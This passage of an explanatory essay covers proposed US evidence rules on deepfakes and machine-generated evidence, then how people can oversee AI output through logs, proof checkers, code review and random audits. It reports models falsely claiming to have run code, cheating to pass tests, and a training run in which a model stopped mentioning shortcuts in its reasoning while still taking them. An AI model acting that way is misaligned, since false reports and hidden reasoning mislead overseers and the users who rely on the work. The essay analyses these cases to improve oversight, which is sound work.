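The first step would stop litigants from forcing a hearing just by saying "deepfake". Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, 10 of them fabricated. If a bare objection were enough, opponents might force hearings on 90% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine recordings. Requiring evidence might reduce those shares to 60% and 2%.

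| | Bare objection is enough | Objection needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes examined, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Genuine recordings examined, out of 990 | 198 | 20 |
| Share of examined recordings that are fake | 4% | 23% |

With these invented figures, the requirement would spare the court 181 hearings but let three more fakes through without a hearing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is at stake, and a fake that sends someone to prison does far more harm than an unnecessary hearing.

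Of the 914 surveyed judges who had not met a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing before looking further into authenticity. Among judges who described what they would want, 42% asked for minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement or a technical sign of fakery, and 35% asked for a reasonable argument. Only 3% would insist on an expert at that stage. Judges who had not met a deepfake challenge supported changing the rules by 55% to 45%, but only five of the 15 who had met one did.

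The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and outside evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight entries concern what someone can see or hear in the recording. This is consistent with how poorly people judge images by eye, but it favors litigants who control the original file and its history, such as a company with complete logs, over someone who has only a forwarded copy because their phone broke.

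The emphasis on a file's history also reflects what AI companies told the committee in October 2026. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method of detecting AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic media (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). Both speakers have worked on provenance standards, which would matter more if detection failed.

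### The draft rule on machine-generated evidence

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated. Under the existing Rule 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. But a litigant might avoid that test by presenting a program's output without an expert, for example through someone who ran a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a program.

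Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the proposal in May 2026. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but let the court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could show a system was reliable.

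Critics also disagree about whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Neither rule was in force in December 2026. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee decided in 2025 to keep Rule 901(c) ready in case problems arose. The committee still had not approved the rule when it met in October 2026, and it had declined in May to advance Rule 707. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were slowly moving toward shelving the whole AI project. Ontario may move faster. Wilbur's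 *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee was due to publish draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November.

### What a claim of fakery should do to a jury

Even if a judge admits a recording, a defendant can tell the jury that it is fake. The experiments on politicians' denials are only an indirect guide to how jurors would respond. Participants mostly read or watched a single item and a short response, whereas jurors hear cross-examination and other evidence and discuss the case together. Jurors must also apply a demanding standard of proof, so a denial that persuades few of them could still change a verdict.

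Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, but suppose a juror will convict only if at least 95% sure. The recording and the other evidence have made the juror 98% sure (odds of 49 to 1). The defendant then claims the recording is a deepfake. If every innocent defendant would make that claim and 80% of guilty ones would too, the odds should fall to about 39 to 1, or 97.5%, and the juror should still convict. If only 20% of guilty defendants would make the claim, the juror's confidence should fall to about 91%, and the juror should acquit.

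A juror who instead reasons that any video could be fake, without asking how likely this one is, may acquit in both cases. Researchers could measure that mistake in mock trials by showing some juries a genuine recording with an unsupported claim that it is fake, others the same recording with specific evidence of tampering, and others the recording with no challenge. Like any test for generalized skepticism, the trials would also need to include fabricated recordings.

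## Overseeing evidence that AI systems produce

A lawyer cannot cross-examine a program, and people who rely on AI at work have much the same problem. An AI system may answer a question, report that it has tested some code, write out its reasoning or submit a proof, and they have to decide how much to believe it. The output's value as evidence depends on how rarely an AI system would produce it if the claim were false. This is true even though the output rarely pretends to be a recording, as a deepfake does, and even when a falsehood is a mistake rather than a deception. The table sorts AI output by how easily a convincing falsehood can arise and how easily someone can catch it.

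| Output | Cost of producing a convincing falsehood | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Almost nothing | From a quick search to days of research |
| Report of work done | Almost nothing | Low if someone can rerun the work or read a log |
| Written reasoning | Almost nothing | High, because nobody can simply read the computation behind it |
| Computer code | Low | High for a person, lower for automatic tests |
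| Machine-checked proof | Prohibitive, if the checker works | Low for the proof, higher for the statement it proves |

### Assertions

Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets a model decline to answer. The firm looks at the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

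Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, guesses on a share g of the other questions, and always guesses wrong. Then

share of its answers that are right = k ÷ [k + (1 − k)g]

The table assumes that every model knows 60% of the answers, so it shows only the effect of guessing.

| Model | Guess rate | Questions answered | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 97% | 62% |
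| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 62% | 97% |

At the 59% rate, acting on an unchecked answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.5 times the benefit of a right one. At the 4% rate, the limit is about 37 times.

A test that counted only correct answers would give all four models the same score, and a lucky guess would raise a model's score. AA-Omniscience's main index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining to answer, according to Artificial Analysis. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 58 in this example and GPT-6.2 Astra about 36.

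How often a model is wrong in everyday use depends on how many questions it can answer on the subject, as well as on these rates. A model that can answer 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is right in 97% of the answers it gives, as good as the most cautious model in the table. Someone who learned to trust it on familiar subjects would therefore trust it too much on obscure ones. A wrong guess can be as fluent as a right answer, so the wording gives little warning.

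### Reports of work done

An AI agent can write that all tests passed whether or not it ran any. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. It sometimes defended the claim when users questioned it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites further cases from software development, including incomplete work and models that cheated to get past failing tests. One paper it cites, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to end a program early so that the tests never ran. These cases show that false reports happen, but not how common they are.

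An agent's report that it did something adds little evidence if the agent would have made the same report without doing it. Suppose an agent skips a required test in 10% of tasks and claims to have run it in 80% of those. If it always reports the tests it does run, its report raises a manager's confidence that the test took place only from 90% to 92%. Suppose instead that a separate system keeps a log the agent cannot edit, and the log wrongly shows a test in only 1 of every 1,000 tasks where the agent skipped it. An entry in that log raises the manager's confidence from 90% to 99.99%.

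### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that made such signs less reliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts there.

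Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table shows how this affects the value of reasoning that mentions no shortcut. It assumes that the share of solutions containing shortcuts started at 20% and rose by 26%, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken.

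| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts left unmentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Effect of "no shortcut mentioned" on the odds that there was none | × 8.9 | × 2.7 |
| Solutions with a shortcut | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 3% | 11% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the model had improved. Google could tell that it had not because it also examined the solutions.

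The run was small and produced no model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But there is good reason to blame the penalty, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Baker and colleagues also found in 2025 that a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Dragan and Popa cite the Google run as an example of why the company does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

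### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program verifies each step, so persuasive wording cannot hide an invalid one. A reader therefore has to trust the checker and the proof's assumptions, but hardly has to trust the author. Lean can list those assumptions, which lets the reader see whether the author simply assumed the difficult part.

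However, a proof checker such as Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no two positive cubes add up to another cube. Suppose an AI system claims to have refuted it and submits a formal proof that there are whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. But the statement leaves out the word "positive", so proving it does not refute the theorem. A formal statement can also differ from the author's claim because it assumes a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it trivially true, or because it defines a familiar term in an unfamiliar way.

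Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, most of the remaining doubt should be about whether the formal statement matches the claim. If 20 of every 1,000 accepted proofs have a statement that doesn't match, an accepted proof supports its claim 98% of the time. If an expert reads the statements and catches 18 of those 20, the figure rises to 99.8% for the proofs that remain. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but the expert may also have to read many definitions.

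A contributor to *AI-generated conference submissions*, a mailing-list discussion among programming-language researchers, suggested that papers written with AI might deserve more trust than others if AI helped authors include machine-checked proofs. This is reasonable if someone has checked that the formal statements match the paper's claims. The proofs don't help with claims that nobody can state formally, such as the claim that a result is important.

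### Overreliance on AI answers

People often skip a check even when it takes only a minute or two. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about short news and history videos, such as which gallery thieves had entered in the 2025 Louvre robbery. Participants answered three questions in each of three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds but gave plausible false answers in the third, and nobody warned the participants about the change. More than 90% of the assistant's answers in that round were wrong.

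The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points on questions where participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, and by 3 to 7 points where they had. It also saved time. The table shows how much less accurate people were with the deceptive assistant than with no assistant.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos under one minute | −9 points | −29 points |
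| Videos of one to five minutes | −5 points | −32 points |

Participants who relied on the deceptive assistant without watching got about 20% of answers right, yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 on a five-point scale in every group. People were slightly less confident when they had not watched the relevant part, but the drop was far too small to reflect their accuracy.

Participants chose whether to watch the video, so the difference between the two columns may partly reflect how careful they were. The assistant had been right for two rounds, which made trusting it easier to justify than the result suggests. But many people had not checked its earlier answers either, so they had weak grounds for thinking it reliable. Over the three rounds, the share of answers people gave after asking the assistant without watching the video rose by 15 to 17 percentage points. Some people had evidently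 become suspicious in the deceptive round, when they asked the assistant and then turned to the video for about 14% to 16% of answers, compared with 8% to 10% when the assistant was helpful.

Checking one answer in the third round would have exposed the assistant about nine times out of ten. Occasional checks are enough to catch a system that has started to fail most of the time, but catching one that fails rarely takes many more.

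Sources attached to an answer don't necessarily help people judge it. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. An AI system can produce a reference as easily as the claim it accompanies, so the reference is weak evidence until someone opens it.

### More code than people can review

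Software companies have long relied on programmers to read each other's code before adding it to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

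The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The table converts the human shares into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

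| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. Approval without comment is also weak evidence that a change is sound, since a reviewer can approve it without reading it closely.

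The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and fewer people were looking for faults. He and colleagues also point out that this measure misses many defects and any long-term problems with maintaining the code. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

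Reviewers of public software projects face a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues analysed repositories from 224 organizations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. These figures are consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The decline in both groups suggests that large volumes of AI-written code can reduce the attention human-written code receives, although some authors may have hidden their use of AI.

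*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. When people took part, they often supervised the AI agent instead of examining the code independently. The paper also describes a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase, so the extra work may depend on the project.

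*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling large numbers of code changes. But interviews suggested that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so the survey cannot show that the tools are useless.

### Cheap papers and the STOC 2027 rules

Scientific conferences have the same shortage of reviewers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes AI tools that help people write papers on important open problems, and even solve those problems, without understanding them or the field. A correct paper used to be good evidence that its authors understood it, much as a tailored cover letter once showed that an applicant had read the advertisement.

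STOC therefore changed its rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, which STOC hopes will discourage unfinished work. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one visible human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may prepare their slides with AI but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

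Explaining a paper on video is easier for an author who understands it than for one who does not, so the video is evidence of understanding. But an author could recite an explanation written by AI, and nobody asks questions during a recording. A good talk also doesn't show that a proof is correct, since people can understand and believe a faulty argument. A conference that cares about both correctness and understanding therefore needs evidence for each, such as a proof checker for the first and a video for the second.

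Submissions surged despite the limit. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027 even under its new policies, and perhaps many more without them. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or a manageable seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, but watching the video is only a small part of judging a paper.

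The machine-learning conference ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. For its position papers, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to attest that people substantially wrote the text, and may reject papers from anyone who attests falsely. An attestation takes no effort to fake, so its value depends on how likely authors are to be caught and how severe the penalty is.

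Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for companies that use AI to develop AI. In a "comprehension audit", the people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to independent experts at short notice, without AI help. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. A memorized script would help much less under live questioning than in a video. The proposal has no track record yet, and nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade understanding.

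### How overseers differ from lay viewers

Overseers have some advantages over someone who finds a clip online. They can require logs, rerun a test or ask for a formal proof, and they can measure how often a system is wrong on their own tasks. The person who finds a clip usually has to judge the finished file and guess how often such clips are fabricated.

Much of an overseer's evidence may come from a single source. Three answers from one model may repeat the same mistake, whereas three strangers who film the same bribe provide nearly independent evidence. Because the source is shared, an overseer who finds one fault can also learn something about thousands of other outputs, while exposing one forger is little help in judging evidence from other people.

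The overseer's judgments can also change the evidence. A forger may never find out that a viewer recognized a fake, but when a company trains a model on a reviewer's verdicts, the model may learn to do better work or to produce work that the reviewer can't fault, as Google's run showed. Punishment also works differently, because a journalist may fear losing their reputation, while there is no good reason to assume that a model has a similar motive, even if the company that sells it does.

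An overseer may not understand an AI system's work at all, whereas most viewers understand what a video claims to show. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People's success at spotting synthetic faces or voices is no guide to how well they would spot a subtle error in AI-written code.

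### Base rates, independent checkers and random audits

An overseer should decide how suspicious to be separately for each kind of task, just as a viewer should for each feed, because the share of false reports can differ between tasks. If a reviewer catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, about 8% of the flagged reports will be false when 2% of all reports are false, and about 63% when 30% are.

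A second checker adds most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 code changes contain a serious defect, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of these, leaving 100. A second AI reviewer might be just as good overall but miss many of the same defects. If it catches only 30% of the remaining 100, 70 get through. A person who catches 60% of defects, independently of the AI reviewer, would let only 40 through, and so would be the better addition despite catching fewer defects overall. Such overlap between AI reviewers is a real concern, since the AI models that Tan and colleagues tested on photographs often missed the same fakes.

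When people cannot check everything, they can examine a random sample. If a share p of items is fabricated and every check is reliable, the chance that n random checks all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of items are fabricated, the chance that 60 checks find none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The table shows how many checks are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the last three rows for their comprehension audits, and the first row follows from the same formula.

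| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of random checks needed to estimate a failure rate hardly depends on the collection's size, if the collection is large. Sixty checks are about as informative about a million reports as about ten thousand, so random audits suit an organization whose output is growing faster than its staff. Auditors have to choose the items at random, because a team or system that could predict which items they would check might take more care with those. Auditors can also examine suspicious items, but should count them separately when estimating the failure rate.

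The calculation overstates the chance of detection if checks are unreliable. If 5% of items are fabricated and an auditor recognizes only 60% of those, the auditor has about a 16% chance of detecting none in 60 checks. A sample can also be less informative when failures cluster, for instance because one faulty tool affects a whole project, unless auditors spread their checks across projects.

Sixty random checks can miss fabrication entirely. If just under 5% of reports are fabricated, the checks will find none about one time in 20. An audit also leaves most reports unexamined. If 500 of 10,000 reports are fabricated, 60 random checks will find three on average. That is enough to prompt a wider investigation, but the investigation comes too late if another fabricated report has already led someone to delete a database or give a patient the wrong dose. When a single false report could do that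 much damage, someone needs to check every report before acting on it.
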